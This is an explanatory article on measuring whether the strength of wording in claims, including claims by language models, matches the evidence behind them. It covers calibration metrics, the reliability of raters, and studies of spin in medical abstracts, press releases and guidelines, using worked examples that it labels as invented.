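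Restrictions on wording have not kept causal claims out of papers. Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, examined 60 observational studies that *The BMJ* published in 2018. Of the abstracts, 48 per cent were consistently causal, 32 per cent were consistently non-causal and 20 per cent were inconsistent. Some of the inconsistent ones reported only an association and then recommended acting on it. Of the 19 papers with consistently non-causal abstracts, 11 suggested a causal aim in the full text.

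The term "risk factor" can also imply causation. Reinhammar and Waernbaum cite a paper that called planned caesarean sections a risk factor for a breathing problem in newborns. The paper predicted that more caesareans would inevitably mean more affected babies, which follows only if caesareans cause the problem.

Ambiguous wording may even make a study more persuasive. In an experiment in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, people rated a study's design and analysis more highly when its abstract used ambiguous statistical language than when it used plainly causal language. They also thought the ambiguously worded study supported policy recommendations at least as well. This is a serious problem for the ban, whose main purpose is to prevent unwarranted conclusions.

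*The BMJ* now decides case by case. *Guiding causal inference research in general medical journals* (Feeney, Islam and Kurth, 2026) summarises the journal's guidance, *How and when to use causal and associational language* (Labrecque and Kezios, 2026), as advice to report causal findings as causal when the question was causal, and to state the assumptions behind them. For the adjusted coffee study, that might produce: "We estimate that heavy coffee drinking lowered the risk of kidney disease by a quarter, assuming that we measured every important difference between the groups."

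One study can therefore be described in three defensible ways: with "was associated with", "may slightly reduce" or "we estimate that". Both sides of the dispute would reject an unqualified "coffee lowers the risk". The sentence that states an assumption is the most informative, but a model summarising someone else's paper often can't tell whether the assumption is plausible. If it can't, "was associated with" is safer, preferably with a statement that the study did not establish a cause.

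### Claims that the evidence licenses

GRADE deals mainly with the effects of treatments, but people also ask models about many other subjects, such as software and materials science. Li proposes a more general framework that separates a hypothesis from a claim. "Coffee protects the kidneys" is a hypothesis. A claim, written Claim(h, s, b, m), combines a hypothesis with a strength, a boundary and a modal status, such as "possible", "supported", "demonstrated" or "discovered". Li also gives the first three of these as examples of strength, so raters might struggle to score strength and modal status separately.

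Evidence licenses a claim when it provides all the support that the claim requires. Any shortfall is what Li calls epistemic debt:

debt = max(0, support required − support provided)

Li judges support on a scale from L0 to L6: a proposed hypothesis, computational support, a controlled experiment, independent replication, evidence of a causal mechanism, general knowledge and practical application. Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates research hypotheses, suggested drugs for a type of leukaemia, and some of them showed anti-tumour activity in laboratory cell lines. That evidence is roughly L2. The claim "Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments" requires L6, four levels higher. The researchers could close the gap with clinical trials or by describing only the laboratory results.

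To calibrate a claim, Li considers every version that is no stronger than the original, discards those the evidence doesn't support, and keeps the strongest that remain. There may be more than one strongest version. For example, "may slightly reduce" is more causal than "was associated with" but less certain, so neither is simply stronger. In Li's framework, the choice between them depends on the field's conventions and the audience's needs. The hardest part is deciding how much support a particular claim requires, which the framework leaves to each field.

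Li's example from automated science is Sakana AI's AI Scientist. The strong claim is that it "autonomously performs scientific discovery". The evidence is that it can generate ideas in machine learning, write code, run experiments and draft papers. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold in the first round of review for a conference workshop, which had a lower bar than the main conference. Li's calibrated claim is that the system automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers and can reach workshop level in restricted settings. This claim is still substantial, but it replaces "discovery" with the production of papers and covers only the field in which the system worked. Li assesses the evidence for this system only, not whether other AI systems have made discoveries.

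Li distinguishes the literal claim from the implied one, which readers may take from a title, figure, abstract or press release. For example, a model might accurately report that coffee drinkers had less kidney disease, but put the sentence under the heading "How coffee protects your kidneys" and add a chart labelled "Effect of coffee". A checker that read only the sentence would miss the overstatement. Li gives no procedure for working out what a heading implies, so a tester would have to ask readers or rely on raters.

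### An audit of claims about language models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with what the papers' methods could show. They used computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals.

Suppose researchers want to know why a model refuses harmful requests. If they find internal activity that predicts refusal, they have shown an association. If they change that activity and the model refuses more often, they have evidence from an intervention. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a given request if that activity had been different.

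Each claim received one rung for its method and another for its wording. "Is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention and "encodes" as counterfactual. "The circuit" also counted as counterfactual, because "the" suggests that no other circuit could do the job. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent had wording above their method's rung, including 12.4 per cent that were two rungs above. The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

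Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the claims independently. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.66 out of 1 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, the latter just below the team's target of 0.6. Agreement was only 0.11 for the models' confidence in their ratings. The original ratings had shown lower confidence where the gap was larger, but with such weak agreement, this pattern may be specific to one model.

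The choice of rater also affected the main result. DeepSeek V3 rated 34.4 per cent of claims as having stronger wording, and Mistral Large 65.6 per cent. Opus 4.5 itself gave 41.9 per cent when it used a fixed prompt. The team's own estimate ranges from 47 to 54 per cent, depending on how conventional phrases are treated, which is a much narrower range than the one between raters. The meaning of "encodes" is also unsettled. The rating guide places it on the top rung, but the team's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

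Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues wanted to measure what a reader might take from the words, and they warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The result is better evidence that a field needs to agree on what its verbs mean before anyone can score its claims reliably.

### What an assistant has to go on

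An AI assistant may base a claim on a document the user supplied, search results, an experiment it ran, or only what it learned in training. Its builder needs a different rule for each of these sources.

When a user supplies a document describing a study, the builder has to decide whether the assistant should follow the document's wording or judge the study for itself. If the assistant repeats the wording, it also repeats any overstatement. A sensible rule is to attribute the conclusion to the authors and limit the assistant's own claim to what the methods support. If the user has supplied only an abstract, the assistant may know that the study was a trial but not how many people dropped out, so it should say that it can't judge the study's quality.

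**Search results.** If several pages report the same study, the assistant should count it once. It then has to rate the studies together, much as in GRADE. Guyatt and colleagues advise relying on the studies with a low risk of bias if there are enough of them and their results differ importantly from those of the other studies. If a good systematic review has already graded the evidence, the assistant can use that grade. If it finds no trials, it should say "I found no trials" rather than claim that none exist, because its search may have missed some.

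Suppose an assistant changes a setting in a program and the program runs faster. Because the assistant made the change itself, repeated runs could justify saying that the change "made the program faster" on that machine and that task. But the assistant also has to report the settings that didn't help. If it tries twenty useless settings and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking helpful, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). Li adds that a model's judgement of its own output is not very independent, and that program tests and proof checkers provide stronger support. If a trusted proof checker accepts a proof, the assistant can say that the theorem is proved.

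**Memory alone.** When the assistant relies on memory, it has no study to grade, and, as with the herbal remedy, its confidence can't replace a grade. But much of what models remember is well established. For example, the assistant should say without hedging that smoking causes lung cancer, even though no trial has assigned people to smoke for decades. For a less settled claim, it could describe the evidence it remembers, say that it hasn't checked that evidence, and look it up if the answer matters. This approach works only if models can recall how strong the evidence was, which needs separate testing.

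An assistant often draws on both the evidence it is given and what it already knows. A user may supply one small cohort study on smoking, and the assistant may write "smoking causes lung cancer." That claim is stronger than the study alone can support, but the wider evidence supports it. A test would be wrong to mark the sentence as an overstatement unless its instructions limited the assistant to the study.

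## Measuring the gap between wording and evidence

After ranking the wording of claims and grading the evidence for them, a tester has to combine the two into a score. Researchers use several scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Some compare the wording with the truth of the claim, some with the model's own confidence, and only a few with the evidence.

### Ten claims to score

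Suppose a model answers ten health questions and makes one claim in each answer. The table below rates both wording and evidence on GRADE's four levels: 4 for "reduces", 3 for "probably reduces", 2 for "may reduce" and 1 for "the evidence is very uncertain". The gap is the level of the wording minus the level the evidence allows. Expressed confidence is the average probability that readers take from the wording, set here at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for levels 4 down to 1. Intrinsic confidence comes from asking the model each question twenty more times. The last column gives the results of much larger trials years later. All the figures are invented.

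| Claim about | Worded level | Allowed level | Gap | Expressed confidence | Intrinsic confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | yes |
| Drug B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| Drug C | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes |
| Coffee | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| Herbal remedy | 4 | 1 | +3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | no |
| Drug D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
| Drug E | 3 | 2 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | no |
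| Drug F | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | yes |
| Drug G | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| Drug H | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no |

The coffee claim rests on the adjusted cohort study, and the herbal remedy claim rests on one tiny study that thousands of web pages repeat. Drug B had excellent trials, but later trials contradicted them. Drug F also has excellent trials, but they rarely appear in the model's training text.

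### Comparing the wording with the truth

Expected calibration error (ECE) requires the expressed confidence of each claim and whether the claim was true. The tester groups claims with similar confidence, measures how far each group's average confidence is from the share that were true, and averages those distances, with more weight for larger groups:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

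Three of the five claims at 0.9 were true, so that group is off by 0.3. The groups at 0.7 and 0.6 are off by 0.033 and 0.1. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18; a perfect score is 0. A real test needs far more claims, because the share true in a group of two or three depends mostly on luck. If readers disagree about what a phrase means, the method of Wang and colleagues splits each claim across several groups, according to how likely readers are to place it in each.

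The Brier score is the average of (expressed confidence − truth)², where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The ten claims score 0.28, and more than half of that score comes from the claims about Drug B and the herbal remedy, which were stated plainly but were false.

The Brier score also reflects how well a model's probabilities separate true claims from false ones, which ECE largely ignores. A model that assigned 0.6 to all ten claims would have a perfect ECE of 0, since six were true, but a Brier score of 0.24. A model that assigned 0.9 to the six true claims and 0.1 to the four false ones would be far more useful. Its Brier score would be 0.01, but its ECE would be worse, at 0.1.

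Both scores treat expressed confidence as a single number. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead give each claim a curve, Beta(α, β), much as Wang and colleagues do for single phrases. The curve's average is α ÷ (α + β), and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree more. Once the truth is known, the tester adds 1 to α if the claim was true or to β if it was false, and calculates how much the curve has changed:

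Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated curve ‖ original curve)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Yeh and colleagues multiply it by α + β so that a falsehood gets a larger penalty when it sounded certain to everyone. If readers' interpretations of plain wording follow Beta(9, 1), the false claim about the herbal remedy scores 3.74 and the true one about drug A scores 0.05, where lower is better. If the average is still 0.9 but readers disagree widely, as in Beta(1.8, 0.2), the false claim scores only 2.18. KL alone would give the false claim 0.37 when readers agree and 1.09 when they don't. If α + β is 10 for every wording, the ten claims average 1.02.

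Yeh and colleagues tested the measure on four groups of answers from a small Meta model, using that model and two other small ones as the readers. Wrong answers that consistently sounded confident scored 2.93, and wrong answers on which the readers disagreed scored 0.49. KL and two other standard measures did not rank the groups in the order Yeh and colleagues expected. But they based that expected order on the same idea of surprise that the formula expresses, so the test shows that the formula works as intended, not that it measures the right thing.

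They recommend the measure for diagnosis but not as a training target. The example suggests one reason. Ambiguous wording improves the false claim's score a lot and the true claim's score slightly, from 0.054 to 0.046, so a model trained on this measure could benefit from writing vaguely. Despite its name, Faithfulness Divergence measures factual calibration and does not use intrinsic confidence.

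All of these measures penalise the claims about drug B and the herbal remedy equally, although only the claim about the remedy was worded more strongly than its evidence justified.

### Comparing the wording with the model's confidence

The usual measure of faithful calibration comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. The score for one answer is

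1 − average of |expressed confidence − intrinsic confidence|

over the claims it contains. If all ten claims were in one answer, the average distance would be 0.12 and the score 0.88. The herbal remedy does well, with 0.9, because the model sounded sure and was sure.

This score can be calculated without knowing the truth, so it works for open questions, but it requires about twenty extra answers to each question and a way to compare them. Yona and colleagues calculate confidence as 1 minus the share of extra answers that contradict the claim. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) score each extra answer 1 if it agrees with the claim, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. The choice matters for long answers, where a model may mention a detail once and never again in twenty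 more attempts. Its confidence in that detail is then 1 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

A simple average over many answers can mislead. A model that always sounds completely certain, and whose intrinsic confidence averages 0.95, scores 0.95 without adjusting its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The tester sorts answers into ten equal ranges of intrinsic confidence, averages the scores within each range, and then averages those averages, so the rare uncertain answers count as much as the common confident ones.

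Five ranges are enough for ten claims. The top three have averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The bottom two, below 0.4, are empty. If the tester assigns each of them 0.5, the cMFG is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.72.

This penalises the model for never having very low confidence, which has nothing to do with its wording. With ten ranges, a model whose confidence was always above 0.6 would score only 0.7 even if its wording were perfect. Liu and colleagues corrected this with cMFG*. The tester sorts the answers by intrinsic confidence, divides them into groups with equal numbers of answers, and weights each group by the width of the range it covers. No group is empty, and the score covers only the range of confidence that the model has. The ten claims form five pairs, which cover widths of 0.15, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the weighted average is 0.88. The correction raised the average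 score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.54 to 0.70.

The new weights also have a weakness. If the model's confidence about drug H were 0 instead of 0.4, the pair containing drugs H and F would cover more than half of the range, so those two claims would largely decide the score. A tester should check how many answers lie at the uncertain end.

A model whose wording ignores its confidence can score above 0.5, the figure both Yona's and Liu's groups give for such a model. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but if intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds 50 per cent sure is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model could beat them by sounding 50 per cent sure of every answer.

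Yona and colleagues also exclude from their scores any question that the model declines to answer, as does *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study of the same problem. In Yona and colleagues' tests, an instruction to express uncertainty raised the share of refusals from 1 to 10 per cent, so the scores before and after the instruction covered somewhat different questions.

### Comparing the wording with the evidence

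To measure evidence match, the tester needs a worded level and an allowed level for every claim, on the same scale. The gaps in the table average +0.7, so the model's wording is somewhat too strong overall. Positive and negative gaps cancel out in that average, so the tester should also report how many claims are overstated and how many are understated. Here the model overstates 50 per cent of the claims and understates 10 per cent.

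*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) made this kind of comparison for literature searches. On a scale from 0 to 4, models rated how closely existing papers answered a proposed research question, and an independent check of each paper then graded the same thing. On questions from newly accepted papers, the models gave a cited paper a 3 or 4 in 43 cases, meaning that it nearly or fully answered the question. The check gave 2 or less in 34 of those cases.

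Averaging the gaps assumes that every step is equally large, although moving from "may" to "probably" might matter more to a patient than moving from "probably" to a plain statement. The shares avoid that assumption but count a gap of +1 the same as a gap of +3. Both measures also depend on what the levels include. GRADE levels measure certainty, so "drug A prevents strokes" has a gap of 0 even if the trials enrolled only men over 60. Scope and advice need separate ratings. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, has separate categories for inflated causation, inflated scope and overly strong recommendations.

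Rank correlation shows whether a model uses stronger wording where the evidence is stronger. For Spearman's version, the tester ranks the ten claims by worded level, ranks them again by allowed level, gives tied claims their average rank, and calculates

ρ = covariance of the two rankings ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the ten claims it is 0.32, a weak relationship, mainly because the model stated the herbal remedy and coffee claims as plainly as the best-supported ones.

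A high correlation doesn't rule out overstatement. Suppose another model words every claim one level above what the evidence allows, except the three already at the top of the scale. It overstates seven claims out of ten, but its correlation is 0.95. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, which mainly tested whether assertiveness and certainty rise together. A model could pass such a test and still be "excessively bombastic or timid" on average.

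### A model that hedges everything

Suppose a cautious model has the same intrinsic confidence as the original model but answers all ten questions with "the evidence is very uncertain". The table compares the two.

| Measure | Better when | Original model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Faithfulness Divergence | lower | 1.02 | 0.48 |
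| Faithful score | higher | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| cMFG | higher | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| cMFG* | higher | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Average gap | nearer 0 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Claims overstated | lower | 50% | 0% |
| Claims understated | lower | 10% | 80% |
| Rank correlation | higher | 0.32 | undefined |

The cautious model never overstates its evidence and does better on all three measures that check its claims against the truth, but a patient would learn nothing from it. Its faithful calibration scores are worse but still look respectable. The problem is visible in the share of claims it understates and in the average gap between wording and evidence.

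The rank correlation is undefined for the cautious model because its worded levels are all the same, so their standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides by 0. Statistical software usually returns a missing value, and a tester who drops missing values would remove the least informative model from the comparison. It is better to report how many claims the model made at each level and treat wording that never varies as a failure.

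Counting hedges wouldn't show whether a model puts them on the right claims. The original model and the model that words nearly everything one level too strongly both hedge five claims out of ten, and they use "probably" and "may" equally often. But they hedge different claims, so the correlation between wording and evidence is 0.32 for the original model and 0.95 for the other. Wording that matched the evidence perfectly would contain seven hedges, but a model could also reach seven by hedging the wrong claims.

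A count of hedges also treats "almost certainly" and "I'm only guessing" alike, and misses "was associated with", which is often the cautious choice. Ghafouri and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how assertive a text would seem to people. Its squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, one of which used a list of words that express confidence.

Real models may also hedge in one direction only. Zyskind asked six leading models whether researchers had already studied each of 40 questions, all from papers too new for the models to have seen. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose yes or no, it correctly classified 98 per cent as unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Zyskind calls this difference of 90 percentage points the reporting gap. When a question had been studied and the models had the paper that answered it, 88 to 100 per cent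 of their answers said plainly that it had been studied. A tester who counted only the total hedges would miss this asymmetry.

### Finding the claims in a long answer

Many fact-checking methods divide a text into small separate facts, which can remove the wording the tester wants to measure. Suppose a model writes in a report, "Coffee may lower the risk of kidney disease. So far, researchers have seen this only in people aged 45 to 70." If the extracted claim is "coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease", the tester has introduced an overstatement that the model didn't make. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reduces this risk by having a model extract each claim and rate its confidence in the same step.

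*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) presents a more thorough method for long reports. Its system, SmoothScore, first extracts the report's main conclusions along with their stated confidence, scope and qualifications. One AI agent then searches the cited documents for support, while another looks for contrary evidence, limits and alternatives. The system groups their findings by topic, and a judge model scores each conclusion from 1 (fits the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

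In one example, a report concluded that generating images from tokens (small coded pieces of a picture) looked more promising than the approach used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The supporting agent found that Emu3, a token-based model, had beaten a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings. The sceptical agent found that Emu3's paper also reported a lower score on an automated test. A checker that stopped at the first supporting passage would have accepted the conclusion.

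Scoring only conclusions also prevents a model from diluting its overstatements with trivial facts. If a report contains five overstated conclusions and 95 correct dates and names, only 5 per cent of its statements are overstated, but that could be 100 per cent of its conclusions. SmoothScore measures only overstatement, though, so the cautious model would probably do very well. SmoothScore also compares claims only with the documents the report cites, so it can't detect evidence the report ignored.

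### How reliable the raters are

Every measure of evidence match depends on people or models assigning levels. Raters who choose at random will sometimes agree, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each label half of the claims as overstated, they would agree on about 50 per cent of the claims by chance alone. If they agree on 80 per cent, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

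Agreement depends heavily on the task. For SmoothScore, two people scored the same 73 conclusions, giving the same score to 58 per cent and scores within one point of each other to 96 per cent. Their κ was 0.62 on whether a conclusion scored 3 or more, meaning that it was at least materially overstated. The judge model agreed with one of them about as well, giving the same score to 56 per cent and a score within one point to 93 per cent. But that person gave a 3 or more to only 62 per cent of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more. A single score of 3 or more from the judge is therefore weak evidence of overstatement, even if average scores can still separate good systems from bad ones.

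In *Verifiable by Construction*, raters judged whether quotations supported clinical claims, which is probably an easier task. Two people agreed with each other at a κ of 0.85 on 70 cases, and the judge model agreed with them at 0.86 and 0.81. Two other judge models agreed less with the first judge model, at 0.79 and 0.65, so changing the judge could change a model's score.

A trained rater can also agree with people overall but not on hedged texts. When 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of explanations by GPT-4, including versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive, their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the scores from Ghafouri and colleagues' trained rater. Among the versions rewritten to sound less assertive, the correlation was only 0.05. The rater could distinguish hedged text from assertive text but couldn't rank the hedged texts, which is a problem because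 testing whether wording matches evidence requires separating "may" from "probably".

The evidence grades need the same scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer much as experts did. When they differed, two Gemini models tended to be slightly more lenient than the experts, and GPT-5 slightly stricter.

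Even a consistent rater can distort the result. If a lenient rater graded the evidence for each of the ten claims one level higher, except where it was already high, the share of claims overstated would fall from 50 to 20 per cent, the share understated would rise from 10 to 30 per cent, and the average gap would become 0. The model would then appear balanced on average, though its wording was the same. This shift is bigger than the study found, but it shows how sensitive the measures are.

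Testers can reduce this risk by having one group rate the wording without seeing the evidence and another grade the evidence without seeing the wording. They can also repeat the calculation with a stricter and a more lenient set of grades. If two models change places in the ranking depending on which set is used, the test hasn't shown which model's wording better matches its evidence.

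## Using studies of spin in medical papers as a test

Texts that are known to depart from the evidence are useful for testing whether a model's wording follows it. Medical researchers have collected many such texts in their studies of spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the study's results show, whether or not the authors intended it. For one experiment, researchers took 30 abstracts that contained spin and rewrote each one without it. Both versions describe the same trial, so a reader who thinks much better of the treatment after reading the original is probably responding to the spin.

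### How reviewers identify spin

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published the most widely used method in 2010. It applies to randomised trials that failed to show what the researchers had hoped. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, used it on 93 trials of heart treatments. Reviewers first identify the primary outcome, the measure that the researchers chose as the main test of the treatment. They then check its result and keep the trial only if the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. Finally, they search the title, results and conclusions for three strategies:

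- The authors emphasise something else that was significant, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup of patients or an improvement within the treated group alone.
- They present the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, or that a treatment is safe.
- They stress the treatment's benefits anyway, with or without admitting that the primary outcome was not significant.

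Reviewers already know the result of the main test, so they can check any claim of success against it. This seems to make spin easier to agree on than the strength of single verbs. Khan's two reviewers agreed with a κ of 0.64 to 0.79 on whether each part of a paper contained spin, whereas the raters in Wührl and colleagues' study of news reports reached only 0.21 on causality.

Khan and colleagues examined papers from six leading journals and found spin in 57 per cent of the abstracts and 67 per cent of the main texts. Most of it was mild. Only five of the 93 abstracts had conclusions that left out the failed primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and called for no further trials. In 2010, Boutron's group had found spin in more than half of the abstract conclusions it examined, while *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 33 per cent of abstracts.

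Studies without randomisation need a longer list of types of spin, because their authors can also wrongly claim causation. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) sorted spin into three categories in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*.

| Category | Example from an abstract | What the study was like |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | Switching drugs overnight "was well tolerated" | 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment |
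| Inadequate interpretation | A drug "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis" | It compared 10 patients before and after treatment |
| Inadequate extrapolation | A programme could affect "other cancers or chronic diseases" | The programme dealt only with colorectal cancer |

Of the 128 abstracts in the study, 84 per cent contained at least one kind of spin. The most common kind was causal language, which appeared in 53 per cent. 27 per cent neglected harms, 26 per cent used promotional wording such as "excellent results", and 20 per cent made unjustified recommendations for practice.

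The figure for causal language depends on a strict definition. Lazarus and colleagues counted "could shorten" as causal, so they would presumably also count "may reduce", which is Cochrane's standard wording for low-certainty evidence. Training a model on their labels would teach it to avoid phrases that GRADE recommends. Definitions of promotional wording vary too. In *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration*, Veldhuis, Nuijts and colleagues (2022) found such wording in 63.5 per cent of 96 abstracts, but they included any favourable use of "significant" without a p-value or confidence interval. The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to which field has the most spin.

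### How accurate sentences can mislead

An abstract can spin a result without using an overstated word. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an abstract about a trial of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Doctors found precancerous changes in 19.9 per cent of the women who had colposcopy alone and 21.8 per cent of those who had it together with a new technique, a difference that was not significant.

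The authors instead concluded that the new technique meaningfully increased detection in women whose earlier test results were mildly abnormal. Among those women, the detection rates were 11.4 and 14.4 per cent. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in one direction and so reaches significance more easily.

The problem with the conclusion is that the authors concentrated on the women for whom the technique seemed to work. A program that rated the conclusion's linking words, hedges and scope would find little wrong. The conclusion gives the right direction, names the women it applies to, and bases its causal claim on a randomised trial, though a reader could object to calling the increase "clinically meaningful". To notice the problem, a checker has to know what the trial set out to test and look for that result in the conclusion.

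Authors can also mislead by leaving out a result. Lazarus and colleagues describe an abstract that reported that internet therapy reduced the symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder but didn't mention that the patients' quality of life had not improved.

### How doctors respond to spin

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin affects expert readers. They chose 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the primary outcome was not significant but the conclusion favoured the treatment. They wrote a neutral version of each, within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A". Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without.

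The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Those who read a spun abstract gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Both groups gave low ratings, averaging 3.6 for the spun abstracts and 2.9 for the others, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. Readers of the spun versions also rated the trials as less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

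Doctors may resist an overstated conclusion when the abstract also gives the result that contradicts it. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 567 Japanese primary care doctors rated the validity of an abstract's conclusion. The researchers had added the primary outcome wherever an abstract had failed to report it properly. On average, the doctors judged the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated. This suggests that omitting a result may do more harm than describing it too favourably, although these doctors answered a different question from Boutron's clinicians.

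Doctors who had led clinical research were better at rejecting overstated conclusions, partly because they were harsher raters in general. They also gave low ratings to sound conclusions more often.

### From the paper to the press release and the guideline

Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Among releases about correlational research, 33 per cent made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. Releases with exaggerated claims were not significantly more likely to get news coverage.

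Journalists seem to have copied the exaggeration, but this is itself a correlation, since an exciting finding might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. The researchers suggested wording that matched the type of study for some releases, such as "may" or "is associated with" for observational research. For others, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show causation, both changes, or neither.

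Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of the news stories where the team had tried to correct the releases' claims, against 52 per cent where it had not. The trial could not have shown a large effect, because press offices rejected 24 of the 59 proposed corrections and most of the other releases were already careful. When the team compared releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence in 60 per cent of stories if the release did too and 32 per cent if it did not, but this comparison was not randomised. Caution did not seem to reduce publicity, since 55 per cent of releases received coverage in both randomised groups.

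*Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined 50 of the health studies shared most on social media in 2015, along with media articles about them. Reviewers compared the causal language with the strength of each study, and thought it was too strong in 34 per cent of the papers and 48 per cent of the media articles. A test that only compared the media articles with the papers would have missed the overstatement in the papers.

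Clinical guidelines are a more serious case because doctors act on them. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, sampled 300 statements from diabetes guidelines. Of the 114 that were causal, 31 (27.2 per cent) used stronger causal language than any study they cited. The share rose to 47.4 per cent when the team also required the cited study to support the content of the statement. Of 83 recommendations, 29 depended on a stronger causal claim than the guideline's own statements contained.

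Some of these jumps were probably justified. One guideline stated that a trial "found statistically significant increases in quit rates" when diabetes clinics offered help to stop smoking. The trial paper said only that the programme "was associated with" much higher odds of quitting. But the trial was randomised, so the guideline's stronger wording fits the evidence better. Several studies together can also support a causal claim that none could support alone.

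### What happened when 22 models read the abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models included general ones, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and others trained further on medical text.

In the first task, the models were given a definition of spin and had to say whether each abstract contained it. Guessing would be right half the time, and the models averaged 67 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 per cent and GPT-4o Mini 85 per cent, while the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. Medical models were no better than general ones.

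Yun and colleagues then asked the models the same questions the clinicians had answered, without mentioning spin. On average, the models rated a treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when they read the spun version, nearly five times the clinicians' difference of 0.71. The difference ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, both small medical models. Only BioMedGPT's falls within the clinicians' confidence interval.

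Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified almost all the spun abstracts when asked, but still rated their treatments 2.50 points higher. It didn't seem to use its ability to recognise spin unless the prompt called for it.

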